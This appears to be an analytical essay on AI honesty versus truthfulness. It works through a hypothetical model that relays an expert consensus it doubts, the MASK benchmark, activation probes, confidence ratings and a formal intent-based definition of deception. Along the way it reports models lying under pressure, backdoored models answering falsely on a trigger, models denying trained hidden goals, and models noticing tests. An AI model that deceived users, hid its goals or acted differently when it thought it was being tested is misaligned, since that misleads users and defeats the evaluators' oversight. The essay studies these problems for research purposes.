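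But no real system is fully truthful, and the guarantee weakens quickly once some errors are allowed. Suppose a well-calibrated model relays 1,000 consensus answers. It is 99 per cent confident in 960 of them, and about 10 of those will be false. It gives each of the other 40 a 30 per cent chance of being true, and about 28 of those will be false. About 96 per cent of its answers are true, which many people would consider a good record, even though it told users 40 things it thought were probably false and most of its errors are among them. Evaluators who rely on the experts might not count any of those 28 errors as negligent.

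Evans and colleagues suggest testing for honesty in addition to applying the truthfulness standard. If evaluators found a system contradicting its own beliefs, they write, that would be cause for worry even if none of its statements were negligent falsehoods. By that test, the doubting model would give cause for worry whenever it relayed a consensus it did not believe.

### Hedged dissent

*Truthful AI* also warns that evaluators could be wrong. A political faction might appoint sympathetic judges, or evaluators might rely on old rulings and on AI systems that learned from them, so that an early mistake lasts for years. The paper proposes that evaluators treat many judgements as provisional, keep re-examining them, and reverse penalties where possible if a supposed falsehood turns out to be true.

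The main safeguard in "Truthful AI" is to let AI systems disagree with the consensus. The paper argues that there is a strong case for letting a system say anything, provided it expresses enough uncertainty and adds suitable caveats. A system could even say that the earth seems flat to it, as long as it added that almost every scientist thinks otherwise. To protect users from skilful deception, the paper suggests that the standard might require a dissenting system to state the consensus position too.

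The third reply, "Most experts hold that p, though I would put it at about 30 per cent," does this. The wording matters because Evans and colleagues distinguish a probabilistic claim from an unconfident one. If a system says that it has considered all the evidence and that the probability of p is exactly 0.3, it is making a confident claim, which evaluators could find negligently false. The third reply instead encourages the user to consult other sources.

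So a model that contradicts the experts might have to report their view, but a model that relays their view need not report its own doubt. The narrow standard permits the third reply but doesn't require it. Evans and colleagues expect users to fill some of this gap by asking follow-up questions, such as whether the system has told them everything it knows about the topic. If the doubting model said yes, it would be stating a falsehood about itself. But the user has to think of asking, and evaluators would need to know what the model believes to catch the falsehood. Evans and colleagues chose a truth-based standard partly to avoid having to determine what a model believes.

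Requiring the AI to state its doubt every time would also have a drawback. "Truthful AI" warns that caveats could become like the terms of service that almost all customers ignore, except that users would see them far more often. The paper expects this annoyance to give developers a reason to use fewer caveats.

### A consensus that was wrong about peanuts

In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep peanuts from infants at high risk of allergy until age three. In *What are the beliefs of pediatricians and dietitians regarding complementary food introduction*, Leo, Dean and Chan (2012) compared this advice with the advice that replaced it and noted that the academy had presented no evidence for the delay. British health officials had given similar advice in 1998, according to *Recent Advances in Management of Pediatric Food Allergy*.

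Suppose a language model that could read the medical literature had existed in 2005, and its credence that withholding peanuts protects high-risk infants was 0.3. A parent asks whether it does, and the model relays the expert consensus by saying yes. Evaluators who follow the experts would not count this answer as a falsehood. Evaluators who looked for the evidence themselves would have found little support for the recommendation, and they might have considered a flat "yes" overconfident. If the model had flatly said no, evaluators who follow the experts would probably have counted that answer as a falsehood.

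The academy replaced its advice in January 2008 with a new report, *Effects of early nutritional interventions on the development of atopic disease*. The report described the earlier recommendations as provisional and found little evidence that delaying solid foods beyond four to six months prevents allergic disease. It did not show that withholding peanuts was useless or harmful, but a model with access to the report no longer had a good basis for an unqualified "yes".

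Ten months later, *Early consumption of peanuts in infancy is associated with a low prevalence* (Du Toit, Katz and colleagues, 2008) gave reason to suspect that the advice was harmful. The researchers compared Jewish schoolchildren in Britain and Israel, who have similar ancestry, and found peanut allergy in 1.85 per cent of the British children and 0.17 per cent of the Israelis. In a separate survey of infants, 69 per cent of the Israelis were eating peanut by nine months, against 10 per cent of the British. The researchers also noted that, in studies, removing allergens from the diets of mothers and infants had "consistently failed" to prevent food allergy.

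Even so, they said that current recommendations should stay as they were until a randomised trial was complete, as quoted in FoodNavigator's *Early peanut exposure may reduce chances of allergy* (2008). A person can doubt that a guideline works and still think people should follow it for now. An AI with the same doubt could say both things, which would be more honest than asserting that the guideline works.

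Many doctors were slow to change their advice. In the summer and autumn of 2010, Leo and colleagues surveyed paediatricians and dietitians in the Canadian province of British Columbia. Most of the dietitians recommended no delay in introducing allergenic foods, but the paediatricians were more likely to recommend delaying peanut and egg. An attributed statement such as "many paediatricians advise waiting" could have remained true for more than two years after the academy withdrew its advice. Under a truth-based standard, a model that told a parent this would not be at fault, although the academy's own report would have been far more useful.

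The trial, known as LEAP, reported its results in 2015, and *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy* summarises them. Researchers randomly assigned 640 high-risk infants, aged 4 to 11 months, to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it until they were five. By that age, 17.2 per cent of the children who avoided peanut were allergic to it, compared with 3.2 per cent of those who ate it. The trial did not test the 2000 advice exactly, since the academy had recommended avoidance only until three, but it made the claim that withholding peanuts protects these infants very hard to defend.

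Repeating the claim without a hedge was therefore clearly negligent from January 2008, seven years before the trial's results appeared. The 2005 answer is harder to judge. Evaluators in 2015 could call it false, but to call it negligent they would have to show that a system could have seen the problem in 2005. The lack of evidence for the advice is a good reason to think a system could have, at least for a flat "yes". If the model had said that the academy advised waiting but that the model itself doubted the benefit, its answer would have passed in 2005, and in every later year if it updated the reference to the academy. That answer would also have given the parent a reason to ask a doctor what the advice was based on.

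### The proposal since 2021

Researchers have kept the distinction between honesty and truthfulness, but many now want to pursue honesty directly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines dishonesty as stating something the system believes to be false, and incompetence as stating something false that it assesses to be true. It adds that honesty is "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model assesses to be true. Evans and colleagues made much the same objection four years earlier.

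Its successor, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), cites *Truthful AI* for the idea of training models on suitable data to make them more truthful, but it still defines dishonesty by the system's internal beliefs. It reports that the most advanced models now make things up less often, while researchers have documented distinct cases of strategic dishonesty. Greater accuracy evidently does not guarantee honesty, and this is one reason to measure the two separately, as *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) does. Developers have also written their own rules, including OpenAI's on stating the best-supported position.

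Some recent authors go further. According to Nejati-Mehr and colleagues, Laskowski argued in 2025 that honest AI systems are aligned, meaning that they have the right values, and Bengio and co-authors proposed honesty in 2026 as the key to making powerful systems safe. Nejati-Mehr and her co-authors reject both claims, partly because honesty is only one value among many. But they think their own account of honesty rules out negligent falsehoods and strategic delusion, which only a thinner definition would allow.

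Their account includes a rule they call Consideration. Roughly, a speaker should not say p if she has reason to think the listener would not rely on p if they knew her evidence, given what is at stake for them. In their example, Norma believes from a weather report that it will not rain. She can say so to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a short walk, but she should not say it without a hedge to Bob, who is planning a hike that would be dangerous in the rain.

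A user deciding whether to take a drug to prevent a stroke is like Bob. If the user would hesitate on learning that the model gives p a probability of 0.3, then "Yes, p" breaks Consideration. But a user who trusts medical experts far more than chatbots might still rely on p after learning everything the model knows, including its doubt. The flat assertion then satisfies Consideration, though it may still break the older rule against saying what one believes to be false. To apply Consideration, evaluators would need to know the listener's stakes, whom the listener trusts, and what the model had reason to think about both. Evans and colleagues kept their standard narrow so that evaluators would not have to make such judgements.

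## The MASK benchmark: comparing what a model says with what it believes

Evans and colleagues judged AI systems by the truth of their statements partly because they saw no reliable way to find out what a system believes. In March 2025, Richard Ren and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published a test designed to find this out. *The MASK Benchmark* (short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) applies a belief-based standard to language models by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says without pressure. Anthropic and xAI have both reported MASK scores for their models.

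### How the test works

Ren and colleagues start from the traditional definition of lying, which requires that the model's statement S differ from its belief B (S ≠ B) and that the model intend to be believed. They wrote scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody, such as drafting a press statement or a grant proposal, instead of checking for that intention case by case.

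Each of the 1,500 examples (1,000 public, 500 held back) contains a proposition with a gap in it, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 {was/was not} above 5%", together with the correct way to fill the gap. It also contains a prompt that gives the model a reason to fill the gap wrongly and, in most cases, some neutral questions. The test then runs as follows:

1. The testers give the model the pressure prompt and keep its reply.
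2. They ask the model a direct, neutral question about the proposition three separate times. If the answers vary, they conclude that it has no belief.
3. For yes-or-no propositions they ask two related questions. If those answers don't fit the direct one, they again conclude that it has no belief.
4. A second language model, acting as judge, reads each reply and works out how it fills the gap. A program compares the filling under pressure with the neutral one, and a mismatch is a lie.
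5. The program compares the neutral filling with the correct one, which gives a separate score for accuracy.

The accuracy score measures the model's belief, not its statement. In the terms of *Truthful AI*, steps 1 to 4 measure whether the model is honest, and step 5 measures whether it is undeluded. No step measures whether what the model said under pressure was true.

To check the judge, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand and reached the same final verdict as the automated process in 86.4 per cent of them. They also asked GPT-4o, after it had answered under pressure, to step out of its role and say whether its answer had been true. Its replies matched the MASK labels 83.6 per cent of the time.

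### Scores in 2025 and since

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 per cent. No model was plainly honest in more than 46 per cent. Among the 27 models whose training compute they compared, accuracy rose with compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). In a forum post about *The MASK Benchmark*, they wrote more cautiously that they were confident that honesty does not improve with scale, but not confident that it gets worse.

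Some later models do far better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the private examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an honesty score of 72.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4, using extended reasoning, has 95.3. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of an Anthropic report from April 2026, gives 95.4 per cent for Claude Mythos Preview and 90.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. But Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, according to its *System Card*, which Anthropic published in September 2026. It more often follows a developer's instruction to assert something it knows to be false when it judges the falsehood to be low-harm. A model might easily see no harm in following an instruction to give the expert consensus on a drug.

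Scores from different developers are hard to compare. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses the rate of lying on MASK as its measure of deception. The forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that an earlier xAI model, Grok Code Fast 1, had been dishonest in 71.9 per cent of cases, above the company's limit of 50 per cent. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, revised in August 2026, reports rates of 1.90 per cent for Grok 4.6 and 0.67 per cent for Grok 4.5. But these figures come from "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts a reply as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. Readers can't tell from the scores how much of the drop comes from the new grading.

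The usual honesty score is also generous, because it counts every example in which the model did not lie, including evasive replies and cases where the testers found no belief. Scale Labs puts such cases at roughly 25 to 35 per cent of responses, depending on the model. A model that is honest in 50 examples out of 100, lies in 20, and evades or lacks a belief in 30 scores 80 per cent. When a reader of the forum post proposed leaving these cases out, the researchers replied that an appendix to *The MASK Benchmark* has a version of the score without the missing beliefs, though it still includes the evasions. Missing beliefs matter a great deal when a model is unsure of what it says.

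### The doubting model under MASK

MASK covers facts that anyone can look up and leaves out widely debated ones, so it probably would not include a question like the one about the drug. An evaluator can still apply its method to that question by replacing the pressure prompt with the consensus policy.

If the policy is a sentence in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation), a tester can delete it and ask the model three times whether the drug lowers the risk of stroke. Suppose the model answers "no" each time, but says "Yes, p" when the policy is restored. That flat assertion is a lie because it differs from the model's belief. It would be a lie even if the drug worked, and the test would then mark the model as dishonest and its belief as inaccurate, although the user heard the truth.

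A developer could instead train the policy into the model. The policy then covers the neutral questions too, because they are ordinary factual questions. The model answers "yes" all three times, and it answers "yes" again to the related question of whether patients on the drug should expect fewer strokes. The testers record a belief in p, find that the flat assertion agrees with it, and classify the model as honest. If the drug turns out not to work, the model loses a point for accuracy, and the effect of the developer's decision looks like a gap in the model's knowledge.

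The consistency checks catch a model that is guessing, because guesses vary, but they don't help distinguish a belief from a trained policy of reporting the consensus. Such a policy produces the same answer every time, and the more thoroughly the developer has trained it, the more it resembles a firm belief.

| Reply | Neutral questions elicited "no" | Neutral questions elicited "yes" |
|---|---|---|
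| Flat assertion | Lie | Honest |
| Attributed report | Lie if the judge takes it as "yes", otherwise evasion | Honest if the judge takes it as "yes", otherwise evasion |
| Attributed report with the doubt added | Honest if the judge takes it as "no", otherwise evasion | Lie if the judge takes it as "no", otherwise evasion |
| Declining to answer | Evasion | Evasion |

Whether the attributed report counts as a lie depends on its wording. Ren and colleagues told the judge to treat "some people say" as no clear answer and "all scientific evidence indicates" as a clear one. "Most experts hold that p" falls between the two. If the judge takes it as a "yes", the model could be counted as lying for a sentence it believes. If the policy has also shaped the neutral answers, only a reply that discloses the model's doubt could count as a lie.

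### A credence of 0.3 in a yes-or-no test

So far the model has answered "no" to every neutral question. Whether a model with a credence of 0.3 would do so depends on how it turns credences into answers. If it always gives the answer it finds more likely, it says "no" every time, and MASK records the same belief for it as for a model that is 99 per cent sure the drug is useless. But language models usually pick their words with some randomness. If this one says "yes" with a probability of 0.3 and "no" with a probability of 0.7, the chance of three "no" answers in a row is 0.7³, or about 34 per cent, and the chance of three "yes" answers is 0.3³, or about 3 per cent. Otherwise the answers are mixed, and the testers record no belief.

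The same calculation for other credences gives these results when the model flatly asserts p to the user:

| Credence in p | Three "no" answers (lie) | Mixed answers (no belief, so no lie) | Three "yes" answers (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 86% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 63% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 63% | 34% |
| 0.95 | under 0.1% | 14% | 86% |

The related questions would also cause some lies and honest answers to be counted as missing beliefs. Real models may not behave in either of these ways. A careful model might answer the neutral question with "probably not, but most experts disagree", and the judge may find no clear answer in that.

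Sorting beliefs into yes, no and none does little harm when the question is whether the poverty rate was above 5 per cent, since a model that knows the answer is close to certain of it, but it matters more when the evidence is contested. A flat "yes" misrepresents the model's state of mind at a credence of 0.3 and, to a lesser degree, at 0.5 or 0.7. If, for illustration, a flat "yes" conveys a confidence of 0.95, it overstates a credence of 0.3 by 0.65 and a credence of 0.7 by 0.25. A test that compared degrees of confidence could measure both gaps, whereas a test with only three categories has to classify one answer as a lie and the other as honest, or record no belief in either case.

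### Whether the neutral answer is the model's belief

Even if the neutral answer is a clear "no", the model gave it in a different conversation and may not believe the same thing when it answers the user. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) at Google DeepMind examined this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, partly by looking at how models treat the MASK prompts.

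In one of those prompts, the model is a secret service agent whose facility may have had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote its reply in the style of a novel, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label this a lie. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was talking to a President. They asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use. All except the smaller model Gemma found most categories of MASK prompt much less plausible than a control set of prompts from real developers. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the question itself may have suggested to the models that the prompts were artificial. But models seem to be getting better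 at noticing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found internal signs that the model took the situation for a test and let this affect a choice.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when the researchers presented strong evidence or used something close to a jailbreak. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect, and after a MASK prompt, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. The researchers concluded that telling Gemini it was Qwen may have changed its belief about what it was, in which case "I am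 Qwen" was a mistake rather than a lie.

A consensus policy might lead the model to play a part, for example by telling it to speak as a medical reference book. It might instead raise the model's credence in p for the length of the conversation, for example by telling it that the experts are the best authority on drugs. In the second case the flat assertion is sincere, and a "no" in another conversation doesn't show that the model was insincere. The example stipulates that the model's credence is 0.3 when it replies, but a tester would have to establish this.

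Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. To make such predictions, we also need some idea of what the agent wants. If an owner knows her dog wants food and sees it run to the kitchen, she can infer that it thinks there is food there. Nobody is sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything. We would equally expect "Yes, p" from a model that believes p and wants to inform the user and from one that doubts p and wants to relay the consensus.

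People's actions can reveal that they don't believe what they say. A chatbot that only talks has little opportunity to act against its words, and when it says "yes" in one conversation and "no" in another, it isn't obvious which answer reflects its belief. Smith and colleagues therefore suggest studying models that act as agents. One could give the doubting model a budget for stroke prevention and see whether it buys the drug it recommends to users. If it spends the money on something else, and cost or supply doesn't explain the choice, its doubt shows in its spending, which the policy about answers doesn't cover.

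The policy might also shape the model's actions, so that it buys the drug, bets on it and plans around it. On Dennett's view, there would then be no good reason to say that the model doubted p, whatever its earlier credence. Other philosophers think a belief is an internal structure that represents a proposition. On their view, a doubt might remain without affecting anything the model does, and someone could then find it only by looking inside the model.

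### What "Telling FIBS" requires of a belief

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) addressed both how to define a model's beliefs and the possibility of examining its internals. They set aside the intention to deceive and tried to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. As with MASK, such a statement can happen to be true. They count a model as believing a statement if any one of three conditions holds, and each condition gives a different result for the doubting model.

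One is contextual evidence, where the conversation contains clear evidence for the statement, such as a search result. If the model had just retrieved a large, well-run trial in which the drug did nothing, it would count as believing not-p under this condition. A mixed set of trials that leaves the model at 0.3 is hardly clear evidence.

Another is training-instilled belief, which applies when a model performs well on a body of training text and could do so only by taking the statement to be true. This does not support attributing the doubt to the model either. The medical literature that a model learns from mostly repeats what experts think, and a model can predict that text well by learning that experts accept p, whether or not it accepts p itself.

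The condition closest to MASK is neutral elicitation. The conversation contains some pressure that should lead the model to deny a statement, and when testers make the smallest change that removes the pressure, the model affirms the statement with high probability. Hollinsworth and colleagues add that the altered conversation must contain no competing incentive. This rules out MASK's error with a trained policy, because a question that triggers the policy isn't neutral, but testers still have to find a neutral question. They can remove a line from a system prompt by deleting it, but there may be no change of wording that removes a policy the developer has trained in. And a model with a credence of 0.3 that answers in proportion to its credence answers "no" only 70 per cent of the time, which may not be high enough.

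### Answers a model encodes but does not give

Hollinsworth and colleagues used probes to estimate whether a model has just said something it believes to be false. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. They built a dataset of 163,016 conversations in which the text itself shows whether the model is contradicting an established fact, trained the probes on it, and then tested them on lies that nobody could recognise from the text.

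One of these trials resembles relaying a consensus. The researchers asked a model multiple-choice exam questions ten times each and kept only those on which it chose the same answer every time. They then added an answer key that gave a different answer, and sometimes the model switched. After that, they asked a follow-up question, such as "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", and compared the probe's readings with "yes" and with "no" filled in as the model's reply. In Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters, the best probe separated switched answers from unswitched ones almost perfectly. The models' leaning towards "yes" or "no" on the follow-up question did about as well. So the larger models contained information that their answer differed from the one they would otherwise have given, although the answer did not mention it.

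The probes could also distinguish lies from honest denials when the wording was identical. Eight models had each been trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having one. The researchers asked each model about goals it had and goals it lacked, and it denied both. They then measured how often a probe rated a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest denial, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance. On five of the eight models, the figure was between 90.4 and 99.7 per cent. The probes also did well on censored Chinese models.

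This is the best evidence so far that someone could distinguish a "Yes, p" that the model believes from one that it doesn't. The evidence does not yet cover claims to which the model gives a credence of 0.3. A model that gives an answer 70 per cent of the time would give it ten times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time, so the researchers' selection removed nearly every question on which a model was seriously unsure. A probe's score also measures how much a reply resembles a known falsehood, and nobody has shown that the score would be intermediate for a claim that the model half believes.

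The failures raise the question of whose belief a probe detects. For a model trained to underperform in mathematics, the detection rate was only 63 per cent. It rose to 93 per cent when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, and the researchers think that without one the model may not have believed it had the goal. They trained another model to steer business customers towards an invented cloud company, Bird Labs, but to behave normally with users on the free service. The probe caught 94 per cent of the lies when the model denied this goal to business customers, but only 2 per cent when it gave free users the same denial. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the persona the model adopts for free users might be said to believe that it has no hidden goal. A model trained to relay consensus could likewise have a persona for answering the public that accepts p, while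 the same network gives p a probability of 0.3 when it works as a research assistant. In that case, a probe applied to its answers to the public would not detect a lie.

### Asking how likely and how defensible

Asking a model for a number may be the simplest way to detect partial doubt. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) had models give two ratings with each answer, both on a ten-step scale from 0 to 1. Belief is how likely the answer is to be correct. Commitment is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged, whether or not it is true. The gap is commitment minus belief.

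Researchers tested three open-weight models, Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, on 734 scenarios, 334 of them from MASK. They used the system prompt to request either a correct or a false answer and to vary how persuasive it should be. Another language model read the reasoning and the answers and flagged attempts to mislead.

When the models were instructed to deceive, they assigned an average probability of between 0.05 and 0.12 to their deceptive answers being correct (their belief). Their average commitment to those answers was much higher, from 0.21 to 0.52. Instructing Qwen to show the greatest possible certainty raised its commitment on one set of scenarios from 0.44 to 0.85, while its belief hardly changed (0.07 to 0.05). The pattern was weaker when nobody had asked for a falsehood, but for Qwen and GLM, average commitment still exceeded belief among deceptive answers in all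 eight comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.31. Among the other answers, it was slightly lower than belief. When human readers compared pairs of deceptive answers, they said 78 per cent of the time that they would be more likely to follow the one with higher commitment.

These ratings suit the doubting model much better than a yes or no. It could rate the likelihood of p at around 0.25 or 0.35, but might rate how well it could defend "Yes, p" at 0.85, since it can cite most of the experts in the field. The gap would be 0.5 or 0.6, as large as many that Asad and colleagues found in models instructed to deceive. But a barrister who doubts her client's story has a gap too, and everyone in court knows that her job is to argue for the client. A gap shows that the model would defend the answer more firmly than it believes it, but whether the answer is dishonest still depends on what it leads the user to think.

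The belief ratings were moderately good at identifying deceptive answers. When no one had asked for a falsehood, Qwen's deceptive answers had lower ratings than its non-deceptive ones in 86 to 88 per cent of random pairs. For GLM, the figures were 72 and 83 per cent. The low ratings did not depend entirely on the original conversation. When the two models rated the same answers afresh, without the earlier instructions, the deceptive ones averaged 0.16 to 0.56, compared with 0.77 to 0.81 for the rest.

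But training can change the ratings as well as the answers. Asad and colleagues examined models with a "backdoor", meaning they had learned to answer factual questions wrongly whenever an irrelevant cue, such as a woman's name, appeared in the prompt. Two of them rated their false answers at 0.84 and 0.87 for belief, as though they thought the answers were true. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen on nearly 22,000 examples of unethical choices. Its commitment to deceptive answers rose by about 0.1, but its belief in them barely changed.

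Training a model to give the consensus answer is more like the backdoor training, because it rewards particular answers to factual questions. It might therefore teach the model to say "about 90 per cent" when someone asks how likely p is. The model could be relaying the consensus again while still doubting p, or the training might have removed its doubt. Asad and colleagues state that their ratings are reports and do not establish what a model believes internally.

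The developer is in the best position to find out whether the model doubts p. It can keep a copy of the model from before the policy training, ask that copy for a probability, and compare the result with what the finished model says, does and encodes. A probability of 0.3 from the earlier copy would show that the model once doubted p. To show that it still does, the developer would need evidence of doubt in the finished model, such as a choice it makes on a task the policy doesn't cover.

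## A formal definition that requires intent

If deception requires intent, a developer could prove that its model doubts p without showing that the model deceives anyone. Intent-based definitions are hard to apply to machines because people disagree about what it takes for a machine to have an intention. In 2023, Francis Ward and co-authors proposed a definition that infers both belief and intent from how an agent's behaviour would change if its circumstances changed. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition and illustrates it with a small war game.

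### The war game

The definition uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of how agents' choices affect one another. An arrow from variable X to variable Y means X influences Y. Chance determines some variables, agents choose others, and the rest represent what each agent gains (its utility). Each agent picks the strategy that maximises its expected utility.

In the war game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It knows its type, but its opponent, the target, does not. The signaller defends or retreats, and the target sees this and decides whether to attack. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, and another 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or not attacking a strong one. The two settle into strategies that neither can improve on alone, in which the signaller always defends and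 the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

Under this definition, an agent *believes* a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. Suppose the signaller is weak and defends. The target holds back, as it would if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. So the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

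An agent *intends* an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one strategy over another. The test is whether the agent would be just as content with the alternative if the outcome were guaranteed. For example, a weak signaller gets a utility of 2 by defending but only 1 by retreating, because a retreat suits it but brings an attack. If the target were certain to hold back, the signaller would get 3 by retreating, so it would retreat. It must therefore be defending in order to prevent an attack.

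A speaker S deceives a listener T about a claim if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes the claim, and the claim is false.
3. S does not believe the claim.

The weak signaller meets all three conditions. It has observed its own weakness, so it does not believe that it is strong. Condition 1 is a little easier to meet than the usual requirement of intentionally causing a false belief, because the signaller only has to intend what the target *does*.

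### Two ways of training the model

Suppose the drug does not lower the risk of stroke, and the user will take it only if the model says "Yes, p". A developer trains two copies of the doubting model. The matching model gets a reward of 1 whenever its text matches the expert consensus, and the persuading model gets 1 whenever the user takes the drug. Assume each has learned to maximise its reward. Both say "Yes, p", and the user takes the drug.

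The user would also have taken the drug after observing that it worked, and would have refused it after observing that it did not. The user therefore believes p, which is false, so condition 2 holds for both models. It would hold even for a user who thought the drug only 60 per cent likely to work and took it as a gamble, because only the action counts. Assume for now that neither model believes p, which satisfies condition 3. The verdict then depends on intent. The test for intent compares the answer "Yes, p" with the model's own view, "Probably not".

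| | Reward for "Yes, p" | Reward for "Probably not" | Reward for "Probably not" if the user will take the drug anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Persuading model | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the user were guaranteed to take the drug, the matching model would still say yes, because it would still lose its reward for departing from the consensus. The user's decision was therefore not its reason for saying yes, so condition 1 fails and the definition does not count it as deceptive. With the same guarantee, "Probably not" would serve the persuading model just as well as "Yes, p". That model said yes to get the user to take the drug, and it meets all three conditions.

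The diagram gives the same result. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Reasons that Agents Act* that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The matching model's answer affects the user, but no such path runs through the user because nothing the user does affects the model's reward.

The user's mistake is therefore a side effect for the matching model. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the fire. He knew the car would burn but did not intend it, because he would still have wanted the fire if the car had been guaranteed to burn anyway. The law sometimes uses a wider notion, indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what a person sets out to do. If condition 1 accepted indirect intent, it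 would apply to a matching model that could foresee that the user would almost certainly follow its advice.

If the drug works, condition 2 fails and neither model deceives the user about p, although the persuading model's motive is the same. But the definition applies to one claim at a time, and the user may also believe that *the model thinks the drug works*. If the user would refuse the drug on learning of the model's doubt, then the user holds that belief in the behavioural sense, and the belief is false. The persuading model intends the decision that depends on it, so it deceives the user about its own assessment even when p is true. The matching model does not, because it lacks the intent.

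A real reward might combine the two schemes. Suppose the model earns 0.5 for matching the consensus and 0.5 if the user takes the drug. "Yes, p" earns 1 and "Probably not" earns nothing. If the drug-taking is guaranteed, "Probably not" still earns only 0.5, so the model has no intent under the simple test. Ward and colleagues address this problem with the example of Alice, who gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, but would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. Under their refined test, several outcomes are guaranteed together, and all of them are intended if no smaller set would make the alternative equally good. Guaranteeing both the match and the drug-taking raises "Probably not" to 1, so the model intends both. The finding that the matching model lacks intent therefore depends on keeping users' reactions out of the reward entirely. Even adding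 users' approval ratings could create intent, if users approve of answers that they go on to follow.

Sahbane and colleagues used a similar separation as a safety measure. During training, they cut the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's, so that the signaller could gain nothing by influencing the target. In the war game, the weak signaller learned to retreat. In a second game, the signaller could earn a reward only by influencing the target's guess at a number, towards either the right answer or a wrong one, so it learned nothing. An alternative called shielding, which checks each promising new strategy for deception and rejects those that fail, produced the best honest strategy in both games. Cutting the arrow made the weak signaller honest because retreating then earned it the most reward. The matching model would still earn the most by reporting the consensus if its arrow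 were cut, so it has no intent to deceive, but it gives the user the same false belief.

### An answer that would be the same either way

Knowing that a model has a credence of 0.3 is not enough to apply condition 3, because the definition bases belief on behaviour. The matching model and the persuading model would both say "Yes, p" even after observing that the drug was useless, as long as the consensus stayed the same. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* calls an agent's belief about a claim "unidentifiable" when the agent would act the same way whether the claim was true or false.

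As Sahbane and colleagues define belief, an agent believes p only if it would act differently on observing that p was false. Neither model would act differently, so neither believes p, and condition 3 holds. But condition 3 would also hold for a persuading model with a credence of 0.99 in p. If the drug turned out to be useless, that model would count as deceptive even though it had said what it thought was true. This classification can be defended, since a salesman who would praise the drug whatever he knew about it is hardly honest, but the classification doesn't depend on whether the model doubts p.

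Other versions of the condition give the opposite result. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* requires that the algorithm's behaviour "would differ" if the claim were actually true. A model that says yes whether or not the claim is true does not meet this requirement, so it does not deceive. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, treat a model as believing whatever it consistently says when asked directly. A model trained to answer with the consensus therefore counts as believing it, and does not deceive under this definition either.

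The credence of 0.3 makes no difference in any of the three versions. It would matter only if the game included another decision that the model made based on its own assessment, such as how to spend a stroke-prevention budget.

### Testing a real model's intentions

An advantage of the intent test is that anyone can try it by changing a prompt. Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that a user thought they were having a heart attack and wanted to know whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. The change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. A tester could likewise have the user tell the doubting model, "I've already decided to take this drug," and see whether its answer changes from "yes" to "probably not".

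A changed answer can be misleading evidence of intent, though. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. If applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the instructions until the user named C-4, or that the name made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, a user who says they have decided to take the drug might prompt a model to think about side effects. Smith and colleagues see this as a general obstacle to counterfactual tests, because a new context may change a model's beliefs or start it role-playing.

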